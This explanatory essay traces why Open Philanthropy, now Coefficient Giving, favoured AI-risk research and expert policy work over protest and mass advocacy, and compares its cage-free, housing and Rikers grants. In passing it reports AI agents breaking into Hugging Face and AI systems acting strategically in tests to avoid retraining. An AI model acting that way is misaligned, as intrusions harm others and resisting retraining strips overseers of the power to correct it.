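# Why Open Philanthropy Avoided Funding Protest and Mass Advocacy on AI Risk

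## Who decides on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and what counts as mass advocacy?

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that looks for effective ways to give money away and recommends grants for wealthy donors to make. Its causes range from malaria and lead poisoning to farm animal welfare. It began funding work on the risks of artificial intelligence in 2015 and has long been the largest philanthropic funder of efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as humans losing control of very capable systems.

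For most of that time, its AI money went to technical research, training programmes, think tanks and advice to officials. The public record shows very little going to advertising campaigns, grassroots groups or street protest, although groups demanding a halt or slowdown in AI development have been active since 2023. People who work on AI risk disagree about why. Any answer depends on who decides on grants and which activities count as mass advocacy.

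### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence behind them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz asked GiveWell in 2011 for guidance on their new foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell and Good Ventures together set up GiveWell Labs, which could look into any cause anywhere in the world. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and dropped the word "Project" in 2019.

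The reasons for the separation show an organisation preparing to do contentious things. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that Open Philanthropy's work was much more debatable than GiveWell's, and that he did not want it to damage GiveWell's reputation for being relatively uncontroversial. He wrote that the new body would be a limited liability company (LLC) because a private foundation, despite its tax benefit, would have limited the staff time that could go into opportunities other than ordinary charities. He could imagine recommending political contributions, for example to candidates for district attorney who favoured criminal justice reform. The two organisations still have ties. GiveWell (2017) lists Tuna on its own board and Hassenfeld on Open Philanthropy's.

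Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 had to do with donors. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the communications director wrote that for most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that many outsiders treated the two as the same thing. By then other donors had become a core part of the work. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from them in 2024, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the 2025 figure at over $200 million, out of a total of more than $1 billion.

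That still leaves Good Ventures with most of the money. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* continues to describe the organisation as the foundation's outsourced staff, and the two often act jointly. For example, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a commitment in both their names on November 30, 2026.

### How a grant gets made

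Most grants begin with a member of staff. As Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes it, an investigator identifies a person or organisation, holds a first conversation and, if interested, writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator carries out a fuller investigation, which usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then makes the case in writing to a manager and senior leadership, who give or refuse "conditional approval".

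The LLC that employs the investigators generally does not pay grants. It recommends them to a body that does, which carries out legal checks and formally makes the final decision. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the main bodies: its own public charity, the Good Ventures Foundation, a separate Action Fund with more freedom to support political work, and donor-advised funds (accounts at a large charity from which a donor suggests grants).

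Refusals at this last stage are extremely rare. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants were funded, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. This figure doesn't measure the donors' full influence, because it covers only proposals that had already passed internal review, and staff have little reason to spend months on a grant they expect the donor to reject. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in 2024, recommendations in those areas stopped reaching it, which a count of late refusals would miss.

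The donors also have a say well before the final stage. Moskovitz and Tuna hold two of the four seats on the board that governs the LLC, and Tuna chairs it. Both sat on the boards before the renaming too, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Staff still had great influence over what the donors saw, because Good Ventures had no employees of its own at the time and relied largely on Open Philanthropy's research.

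Individual programme officers had some discretion. Under the rules in Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, senior staff had to be able to imagine supporting at least 90% of an officer's grantmaking if they knew more about it. The remaining 10% was "discretionary" and went through a much shorter process, with basic checks against grants that would create risks for Open Philanthropy itself. In principle, one enthusiastic officer could therefore have funded a small campaign group without persuading everyone else, if the grant passed those checks.

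### What "did not fund" can mean

If a protest group isn't among Open Philanthropy's published grants, the simplest explanation is that nobody there considered it. Staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally hold open calls for proposals, so they could miss a group outside their networks without having formed any view on protest.

Staff may also have considered the group and declined to fund it. Their reason could have been a weak team, an unclear plan, a better use for the money or an objection to protest as a tactic. Or staff may have liked the proposal while the donor, Good Ventures, did not. Since staff can anticipate the donor's answer, such a case might never produce a formal refusal.

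Staff may also have referred the group to another donor. Coefficient Giving prepares "custom grant portfolios" for philanthropists who want to choose individual grants themselves, especially in areas where it thinks a wider mix of funders is important. A grant from one of these donors might appear under the donor's name, and if the donor declined, outsiders would see no grant even though staff had recommended one.

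Finally, the grant may exist without a public page. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* describes deciding, after each approval, whether to publish anything. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* promises basic information about all grants "by default", but the new website replaced the single central database with a set of featured grants for each fund, which makes a complete search harder. A published grant is good evidence that the money was paid, but a missing one is weak evidence of anything, including motive.

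### The range from research to protest

Groups that try to reduce AI risk use many different methods. The table below gives an example of each, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded it.

| Activity | Main audience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | AI developers and other researchers | Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave |
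| Expert policy work | Officials and legislators' staff | Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks |
| Lobbying | Legislators | Center for AI Policy, which pressed Congress for binding rules on advanced AI |
| Public communication | Readers, viewers and voters | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
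| Grassroots organising | Volunteers and the politicians they contact | PauseAI, whose local groups campaign for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems |
| Protest | Companies, governments and the press | Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices |

The funder is most familiar with technical research. According to the CEO's letter, its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood, one of the beneficiaries, runs on a $36 million grant, and that OpenAI asked it to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

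Expert policy work means research, training and advice for people in government and companies. It becomes policy advocacy once a group argues for a particular law or rule, and lobbying is the part of policy advocacy that the law regulates. All of this can happen without public involvement.

Mass advocacy, by contrast, is an attempt to move large numbers of people through advertising, petitions, grassroots organising or public campaigns. Protest is one form of it, and may be lawful or deliberately disruptive. Public communication is harder to classify. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement that is paying for coverage of AI. This coverage may change many people's views, but reporters do not ask their readers to join a campaign. A funder could reasonably support journalism and still avoid mass advocacy,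 so a grant for one is poor evidence of its attitude to the other.

### What US tax law restricts

Tax law is one possible explanation for the pattern, because most of the organisation's grants go to tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024) explains that these charities may not take part in election campaigns and may do only limited lobbying.

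By default, the tax authority, the IRS, measures that limit by looking at all the circumstances, including the time that staff and volunteers spend and the money involved, and a charity that lobbies too much can lose its exemption. A charity can instead choose a fixed formula. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the allowance at 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes and 15% of the next $500,000, with a ceiling of $1 million. Only a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). A charity that spends $1 million a year could therefore spend up to $175,000 on lobbying, including at most $43,750 on appeals to the public.

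Social welfare groups under section 501(c)(4) have far more freedom and can lobby without limit. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) confirms that they can also campaign in elections as long as this is not their primary activity. Private foundations, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, have the least freedom. The IRS charges them a special tax on money spent on lobbying or election campaigns, with an exception for nonpartisan analysis and research.

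These limits are significant, but "lobbying" has a narrow meaning. The federal regulations in the eCFR define grassroots lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation by affecting public opinion. Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations* points out that even a message that takes a side on a specific bill usually falls outside the rules if it contains no call to action. A march that urges people to call their senators about a named bill is probably lobbying, but a documentary about AI risk or a march that asks a company to stop training a model is not.

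Protest runs into a different legal problem only when it involves breaking the law. In *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975), the IRS refused both charitable and social welfare status to an antiwar group because it encouraged illegal acts. The group's main activity was sponsoring demonstrations at which it urged people to block traffic and disrupt the work of government. In *Rev. Rul. 68-656* (1968), the IRS had allowed social welfare status for a group that educated the public on a controversial subject and sought changes in the law. A group built around blockades would therefore probably struggle to get tax exemption, but one that holds lawful marches need not.

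Open Philanthropy also had ways around the tighter limits. It chose the LLC form partly to keep such options open, and it had a 501(c)(4) Action Fund before it became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving now includes projects that involve lobbying among those it can support, and its grants team asks those applicants when and where they would have to disclose the source of the money. Tax law may well explain why lobbying grants involve more paperwork and why some money has to come from a different account, but it cannot by itself explain an absence of grants for public education or lawful protest.

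### Three kinds of evidence about motives

If the law does not explain Open Philanthropy's decisions, the explanation must lie in what people thought, and the evidence for that varies in quality. Announcements, published criteria and the CEO's annual letters are the best evidence of official policy, though an organisation can leave out reasons that would embarrass it or its donors. These public statements have also become less detailed. Open Philanthropy once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts, but stopped as it grew because the practice "didn't scale well". The fullest records therefore come from the years before AI protest groups existed.

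Staff have also given their own views in interviews, on blogs and in online discussions. These statements are often more candid, and they can show what someone with influence over grants believed at the time, but not whether colleagues or donors agreed. The rules for programme officers explicitly allowed for grants that senior staff were not persuaded by, so even the views of a person who recommended a grant may not have been the organisation's.

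The rest is inference by outsiders, including critics and disappointed applicants, based on the pattern of grants. Such inference can show that a pattern exists, and one confirmed grant to a grassroots campaign would refute the claim that Open Philanthropy never funded any. It is much weaker evidence of motive, because the lack of a grant could mean that staff refused a group, that Good Ventures was reluctant, or that no one noticed the group.

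## Why did it begin with research and expert policy work?

Open Philanthropy's explanations of its AI grants between 2015 and 2020 predate the AI protest groups, so they don't assess those groups. They do record staff views on publicity, regulation and the best way to influence governments, which pointed towards research and expert policy work.

### Early doubts about regulation

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was a "shallow investigation", a short study that helped staff decide whether a cause deserved more attention. Staff worried that people might use advanced AI as a weapon or for social control, and that someone might build a very capable system whose goals conflict with human interests. They thought a philanthropist could fund technical research; research in law, ethics, economics and policy; and related education.

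Public campaigns were not on this list. The nearest thing to one was a suggestion from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The suggested topics for a research competition it was running at the time included short courses on AI for journalists, policymakers and other opinion leaders. But staff didn't rule out advocacy. One of their questions for further study was what policy research or advocacy could do to reduce the risk of misuse.

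Open Philanthropy thought that "advocating for regulation would be premature" because people understood the risks and policy options so poorly. Staff also asked whether supporting the field at all might lead to unnecessary regulation. They guessed that it would do the opposite, since careful study would make regulation more likely only if it turned out to be necessary. They thought technical research was especially unlikely to increase regulation, because other people would see less need for the government to step in if computer scientists appeared to be taking the risks seriously.

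Staff had the same concern even about a grant for academic research. In 2015, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1,186,000 to support more of the nearly 300 teams that had applied to its competition, which Elon Musk was also funding. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), staff saw some risk that any work in the field would encourage counterproductive regulation, but expected this grant to reduce that risk on balance. The grant was partly meant to build a research field, so they wanted good applicants to remain willing to do AI safety research in future.

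### Karnofsky's warning about publicity

Karnofsky made the fullest early case for working on AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog post with the same main title as the earlier investigation. The post is not quite an official statement, because he wrote in the first person and described his views as fairly, but not perfectly, representative of his colleagues'. But he led the organisation and was explaining its plans.

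Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected mostly good effects but warned that well-meaning people could easily do harm in this field, and his first example was publicity. Raising the profile of AI risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, and that coverage could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He believed publicity had already distorted media coverage to some degree.

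He feared that early regulation would slow down systems that were doing a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Losing researchers' goodwill would also hurt his plans, because he wanted leading AI scientists to play a central part in safety work. His team had held 25 of the 35 conversations it had recently requested with researchers it did not know well. Most of these people had given the subject little thought but seemed broadly supportive. A funder trying to win them over had good reason to avoid alarming headlines.

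Karnofsky thought policy researchers could cause the same problem, because people Open Philanthropy paid to think and talk about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. But he also thought AI risk had already received enough attention to make premature regulation a real danger, whatever Open Philanthropy did. He was therefore interested in funding institutions that could give the public a credible analysis of whether governments should step in, even if those institutions argued against it for the foreseeable future. He accepted public communication as long as it was careful. In his closing list of risks and reservations, he wrote that he hoped to increase interest in the problem "without causing people to view AI as more threatening than positive".

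Karnofsky's argument is the most direct early evidence that Open Philanthropy's leadership was wary of publicity. It is much weaker evidence that publicity does harm, because it relied on his own impression of the media. It also depended on the state of AI in 2016, when he could reasonably say that existing systems posed few risks.

He also thought that supporting the slow growth of new fields was one of the things philanthropy does best. Since nobody could predict when transformative AI would arrive or what form it would take, he preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, and above all he wanted more technically skilled people thinking about the risks. Unlike a campaign for one particular law, those people could still be useful if early ideas about policy turned out to be wrong.

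### The Nunn-Lugar model

By 2020, Open Philanthropy had a separate programme for AI governance under Luke Muehlhauser. His post on the organisation's blog, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), begins with the Soviet Union starting to break up in 1991, when it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at its nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and other experts wrote a report for it. Carnegie's president then arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

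Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. The Nunn-Lugar Act provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013, the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Money for a report and one well-chosen meeting contributed to a major law, apparently without any public campaign, which would understandably appeal to a funder. But this is a single case, which Muehlhauser picked because it went well, and the senators may have needed little persuading. One of his footnotes quotes an account co-written by Carter, according to which Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar plan. Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. It offers little guidance on what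 to do when powerful politicians are not receptive.

Open Philanthropy had already spent heavily on advice to officials. In January 2019, it recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that good advice would be very valuable, because government decisions about AI funding or regulation might do a lot of good or harm and nobody could yet predict which details would matter. Staff thought highly of CSET's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency and had credibility with defence and intelligence officials.

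Even so, staff worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and cause premature regulation. They went ahead because they believed that CSET shared their caution and would communicate carefully. They would presumably have worried much more about a group trying to stir up public pressure than about a think tank full of former officials.

### When success might do harm

Muehlhauser also argued more generally in his post that it was hard to say which "intermediate goals" would improve the chances of a good outcome from transformative AI. For example, tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

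Open Philanthropy calls this "sign uncertainty", not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm on balance. It differs from the ordinary worry that a project will fail, because the project might succeed and make things worse.

Muehlhauser gives a worked example. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is:

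(0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

Now suppose that the grant also has a 20% chance of doing an equally large amount of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of no effect:

(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but each unit of benefit now costs twice as much.

Whether the grant is worth making depends on what else the money could achieve. Suppose a funder wants at least 25 units for every $1 million. If the chance of benefit stays at 40% and the chance of harm is *h*, the expected value is 40 − 100*h*, which falls below 25 once *h* exceeds 15%. A grant that could not do harm would meet the same standard with only a 25% chance of success. Under its "hits-based giving" approach, Open Philanthropy accepts that many grants will achieve nothing as long as a few achieve a lot, but grants that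 might backfire are much harder to justify this way.

The example also helps explain the preference for research. If a study could show in advance whether the goal was harmful, the funder could avoid the harmful cases, and the expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40. The same study might improve decisions about many other grants. A real study would be less conclusive. The example shows how a small chance of harm can rule out a grant, but its probabilities are invented, so it doesn't show how likely any real campaign was to do harm.

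With this problem in mind, Open Philanthropy focused on four kinds of work:

- Research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, for example at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.
- Research and advocacy for goals that staff had come to believe in, such as better ways to be confident that an advanced AI system will work as intended.
- Building up the field through scholarships, career advice and new institutions.
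- Training and advice for governments, companies and others, for example from CSET.

Advocacy is on the list, so the organisation did not exclude it in principle, but staff had to believe the goal would help. In 2020 they had not settled on a set of such goals because their views were still changing.

Muehlhauser (2021) gave a franker account in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, speaking for himself and not necessarily for his employer. He wrote for readers sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people, he had found very little agreement about which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk, and he suspected there was less consensus than a few years earlier.

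Muehlhauser also wrote that his team had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted, so a shortage of funds probably doesn't explain the lack of public campaigns in those years.

His advice to individuals suggests another reason for the focus on experts. He recommended building credibility over many years to be useful during a possible "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions would arise. He expected many of those decisions to come from technology and national security officials, leading AI companies and perhaps a few chip firms, and he did not list voters or social movements. If a few hundred well-placed people will decide what happens, a funder has good reason to train and advise them directly, even if it is certain which policies it wants.

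### Where the early grants went

Muehlhauser's post lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. They are grouped below by type of recipient.

| Type of recipient | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research centres | 12 | Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, CSET |
| Think tanks | 9 | Center for a New American Security, Wilson Center, RAND |
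| Nonprofits that combine research or legal work with public outreach | 5 | FLI, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Career advice and scholarships | 4 | 80,000 Hours |
| Independent research | 3 | AI Impacts |
| Consultancies | 2 | WestExec |
| International forums | 1 | World Economic Forum |
| AI developers | 1 | OpenAI |

Universities and think tanks account for 21 of the 37, and no recipient worked mainly on protest. The recipients closest to mass advocacy are FLI, which received four grants, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose work includes campaigns. The MacArthur Foundation describes EFF as membership-based.

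However, most of this money had other purposes. FLI's 2015 grant paid for research projects, and Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a later grant as mainly for running another call for technical research. EFF's $199,000 was for preliminary work on policy questions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*. Staff did count the project leader's advocacy experience in his favour.

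FLI's 2016 grant came closer to supporting a campaign. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* explains that FLI could spend the $100,000 on any of its activities, which included a plan to persuade universities, cities and individuals not to invest in the production of new nuclear weapons. FLI intended to spend about $45,000 on part-time student organisers. Open Philanthropy staff doubted that divestment would do much to change nuclear policy, but they saw a need for new voices on the issue and thought small wins could prepare FLI for more ambitious advocacy. They judged the plan by its likely results and did not object to campaigning itself. Because the campaign was not about AI, it is weak evidence of how they would have judged a similar one on AI risk.

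The preference for experts is even clearer in the size of the grants than in their number. The five grants to FLI and EFF add up to about $1.8 million, and CSET's first grant alone was 30 times that amount.

### A field led by experts

Outsiders have offered a broader explanation based on the field's culture. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff argue that people worried about extreme AI risks treated them early on as technical problems for researchers to solve. There is much less for the public to do if progress depends on advanced computer science. The climate and animal welfare movements presented their causes as social problems, so ordinary people could help by eating less meat, recycling or protesting. Campos and Schiff attribute the technical focus partly to the field's origins among academics and other intellectuals, and describe the result as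 an "elite-led project".

Campos and Schiff think the field has lost something as a result. One of their examples is Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who pressured companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly to their employees. The public pressure gave him bargaining power, which he used in those conversations to win specific changes. Campos and Schiff also point out that a movement without broad support has fewer people to call politicians and depends heavily on a few rich donors. But they credit the field's close ties to AI companies with helping it form unusual and powerful coalitions.

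Their account is about the field as a whole and doesn't show why particular people at Open Philanthropy made particular grants, but it fits what staff wrote. Karnofsky insisted on involving technical experts, and Muehlhauser expected officials and companies to make the key decisions. The account may also explain why the early texts contain no sign that anyone considered and rejected a mass campaign on AI, since staff with this background may not have thought of one.

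The lack of groups like PauseAI to fund before 2020 only partly explains why Open Philanthropy began with research and expert policy work. It spent $55 million to launch a think tank, CSET, and could also have looked for someone to start a public campaign.

### How well the uncertainty argument holds up

Uncertainty continued to shape the grants after 2020. In a 2024 post in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a collection of his short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser wrote that his team was unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying, when they might arrive and what could reduce them. Most of its funding had therefore gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge rather than to advocacy for specific measures. In the same post, however, he called for substantial regulation of leading AI companies. He no longer seemed to doubt that some regulation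 would help, although he may still have been unsure which rules were best.

Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm is, by itself, a poor reason to prefer experts to protesters. If nobody knows whether tighter regulation would reduce the risk, a think tank that recommends it to Congress could do harm in the same way as a march that demands it. Nor would this uncertainty be a reason to oppose a public campaign for something clearly beneficial. A funder might still favour the think tank because experts can change their advice as they learn more, while a campaign has to unite people behind a simple demand and can't easily take it back. The 2020 post doesn't make this argument. Karnofsky's warning does apply to campaigns in particular, because he was worried about publicity itself and about making AI researchers hostile to the subject.

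Refusing a grant also has uncertain effects. In Muehlhauser's example, a funder that says no avoids a 20% chance of serious harm but gives up a 40% chance of an equally large benefit. Refusing makes sense only if the money can do more good elsewhere, and the alternatives carry risks too. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it can also be unclear whether technical research helps or harms, although it had met this problem more often in governance. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is an example. Campos and Schiff report that critics believe the grant sped up AI development and so increased the danger, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money anyway. Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to take some risks of this kind, so the uncertainty can't have ruled out funding campaigns by itself.

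The argument also gets weaker as people learn more. Open Philanthropy tried to speed up that learning by commissioning Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The survey went to 229 people with relevant knowledge in October and November 2022, and 107 replied with their views on funding for 53 possible goals. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and a member of the survey team later commented that this and other events had transformed the work to be done and created new chances to influence policy. A funder that waits for research to settle its strategy may miss such chances.

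In 2025, Open Philanthropy's leaders Berger and Oehlsen explained what had changed in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They quoted Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 and confirmed that uncertainty was the reason for the early focus on academic research, new institutions and training. Since then, they wrote, experts had come to agree more about the worst risks, and AI systems had shown worrying behaviour in tests, such as acting strategically to avoid retraining. They still saw substantial uncertainty about how different policies would work, but believed that governments already had many useful measures available. They also valued broad public awareness of AI's risks, in contrast to Karnofsky's worries in 2016.

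Muehlhauser's personal views had moved in the same direction. In a later post, he called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and wanted people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to make their case "loudly and repeatedly". But he thought public argument, though it might be necessary, was far from enough. He still credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies, to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes.

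Berger also still argues for expertise. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), he said philanthropy should build technical knowledge before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the people involved. In 2015, his organisation had hoped the same kind of work would make regulation less likely.

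## Does Open Philanthropy object to protest in general?

Open Philanthropy's preference for experts does not seem to reflect a dislike of protest, given its grants in other causes. It gave tens of millions of dollars to groups that put public pressure on food companies, and it funded campaigns to build more housing and to close a notorious jail.

### How a cage-free campaign works

Most of the world's egg-laying hens live in battery cages, which hold several birds in a space the size of a microwave oven. Cage-free campaigns press supermarkets, restaurant chains and other food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Lewis Bollard, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 to run its farm animal programme, chose these campaigns for his first grants. Bollard (2017), in *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, described how they work:

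1. The campaign groups agree on a single demand. Companies had previously heard different demands from different groups.
2. They approach a company privately. Advocates had spent a decade getting to know decision makers, and they held sessions lasting several days to help food buyers plan the change.
3. If the company refuses, they try to show it the campaign they are about to launch. Many companies gave in at this point.
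4. They launch the campaign. Supporters sign petitions, call and email the company, and protest outside its shops or restaurants. The groups publish videos of hens in its supply chain and buy advertisements near its headquarters. In the hardest cases they recruited celebrities, including Brad Pitt.
5. Once the company makes a pledge, they praise it in trade magazines and use its example to press its competitors.

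Street protest is therefore one of several ways to strengthen a negotiation. *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), Open Philanthropy's summary of research it had commissioned, praises this pragmatism. It quotes Aaron Ross of The Humane League, who had concluded that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming".

### What Open Philanthropy spent and what it got

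The first three grants, worth $2.5 million over two years, went to The Humane League, Mercy for Animals and the Humane Society of the United States. The Humane League received $1 million of the money, partly because Open Philanthropy expected its campaign model to keep working as the group grew. By April 2017, grants had reached $3 million for US campaigns and $3.8 million for campaigns abroad.

Later grants were much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Mercy for Animals* lists $3 million in 2021, $12.47 million in 2022 and $12.38 million in 2024 for that group's work on companies. Good Ventures' *The Humane League* lists another $10 million for the League in January 2025, including support for the Open Wing Alliance, a global coalition of grassroots groups. The four grants total nearly $38 million, although the last was for general support, not only campaigns. Open Philanthropy's *How the Open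 Wing Alliance Has Helped Free Hundreds of Millions of Chickens from Cages* called the campaigns "cornerstones" of its farm animal work.

By 2017, more than 200 US companies had made cage-free pledges, including all of the 25 largest grocers. Coefficient Giving's *Cage-free Reforms* now counts over 2,700 companies worldwide, while the 2025 case study counts over 3,400. Companies have met 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. The share of American hens living outside cages has risen from 10% to 46%, though state laws also contributed to the increase.

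Bollard (2016), in *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*, was confident that advocates had been critical to almost all the early cage-free pledges. For example, Costco's CEO had refused to adopt a cage-free policy, but the company pledged to do so months later as the campaign against it intensified. Burger King made its pledge in 2012, when advocates were turning to the treatment of pigs, and no other major food company followed for two years.

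He was less sure that Open Philanthropy's money had mattered. The first major pledges came before its grants, and he later acknowledged that much or all of the success that followed may have been inevitable. The cage-free campaigns are therefore stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy will fund public pressure than that its grants made the pressure work.

Bollard could also estimate how much a dollar achieved. He took the $2.5 million or so that groups had spent on these campaigns before the grants, and guessed that the pledges would spare 125 million hens a year from cages. He then assumed that campaigning had brought the change forward by only five years:

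(125 million × 5) ÷ $2.5 million = 250 hen-years outside a cage per dollar

Adding the first year of Open Philanthropy's grants, undercover investigations and a 2008 ballot measure in California reduced the figure to about 38. He still thought this case was stronger than the available evidence for leaflets or online ads promoting veganism.

Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group, rejected the demand itself, arguing that hens fared worse in cage-free systems on several measures, including mortality and air quality. Bollard replied that the group relied on an industry-funded study whose design favoured cages. He preferred a Dutch review that gave battery cages a welfare score of zero out of ten and every cage-free system at least 5.8. But Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.8 million for the campaigns and was still investigating the difference between the two systems in April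 2017. So it evidently didn't need to resolve every doubt about a goal before funding campaigns for it.

### Housing and criminal justice

Open Philanthropy began making housing grants in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *Housing Policy Reform* describes the funder as an early supporter of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants governments to allow more building. One grant supported Sonja Trauss, a San Francisco campaigner. Her first group had recruited more than 200 people to join a local chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, in the hope of taking over the chapter's leadership.

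In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave Trauss $300,000 for a new organisation that planned to sue cities for blocking homes and might also bring residents to public hearings. Its staff predicted in *California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund* that controversy would quite likely undermine the group by alienating potential partners, but they still called the grant "a bet worth taking". Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's CEO, led the housing work at the time.

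Open Philanthropy later gave more to a less provocative group, California YIMBY, which advocates for housing laws across the state. It gave the group $500,000 in April 2018, having already funded its founders, who had successfully sponsored a state law the year before. A further $2 million in 2019 paid partly for organising and communications. Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY* justified the 2019 grant partly by citing a "fairly widespread consensus" that California should build millions more homes.

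The criminal justice programme came closer to building a mass movement. In 2015, Open Philanthropy recommended $900,000 for #CLOSErikers, a campaign to close New York's Rikers Island jail complex. It wanted the campaign to create public demand for closure and to make similar reforms easier in other cities by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies people take seriously. Two earlier attempts to close Rikers had failed. Chloe Cockburn, the programme officer, thought that attention from politicians and other elites probably helped, but that the campaign also needed the communities most affected by imprisonment.

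This was a riskier bet than the cage-free campaigns. It was the first major campaign for JustLeadershipUSA, the group that led it, and the first for its partner organisation, although their leaders were experienced. Staff admitted they might be wrong about whether closing Rikers was desirable. As a working estimate, they gave the campaign a 20% chance of success, and calculated the cost of cutting the jail population by 5,000 people for ten years:

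$3 million ÷ (5,000 × 10 × 0.2) = $300 per person-year of jail avoided

They didn't put much weight on this figure because every input was uncertain, but they thought the potential benefit justified the risk of failure.

Open Philanthropy recommended another $4 million in December 2016. Good Ventures' *JustLeadershipUSA* lists a further $63,807 for street canvassers in the summer of 2017. In March 2017, the mayor had committed to closing Rikers within ten years. Cockburn attributed the commitment to JustLeadershipUSA's leadership, but she had chosen the grants and so was not a neutral judge.

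The programme also tried to strengthen protest movements more generally. Open Philanthropy's *Ayni Institute* describes a $40,000 grant to train Black organisers, including some from the Movement for Black Lives. Cockburn could recommend that grant on her own judgement, so it is weak evidence of what her colleagues thought. Good Ventures' *Ayni Institute* describes a $250,000 grant, partly for research on how to measure a group's ability to mobilise large numbers of people.

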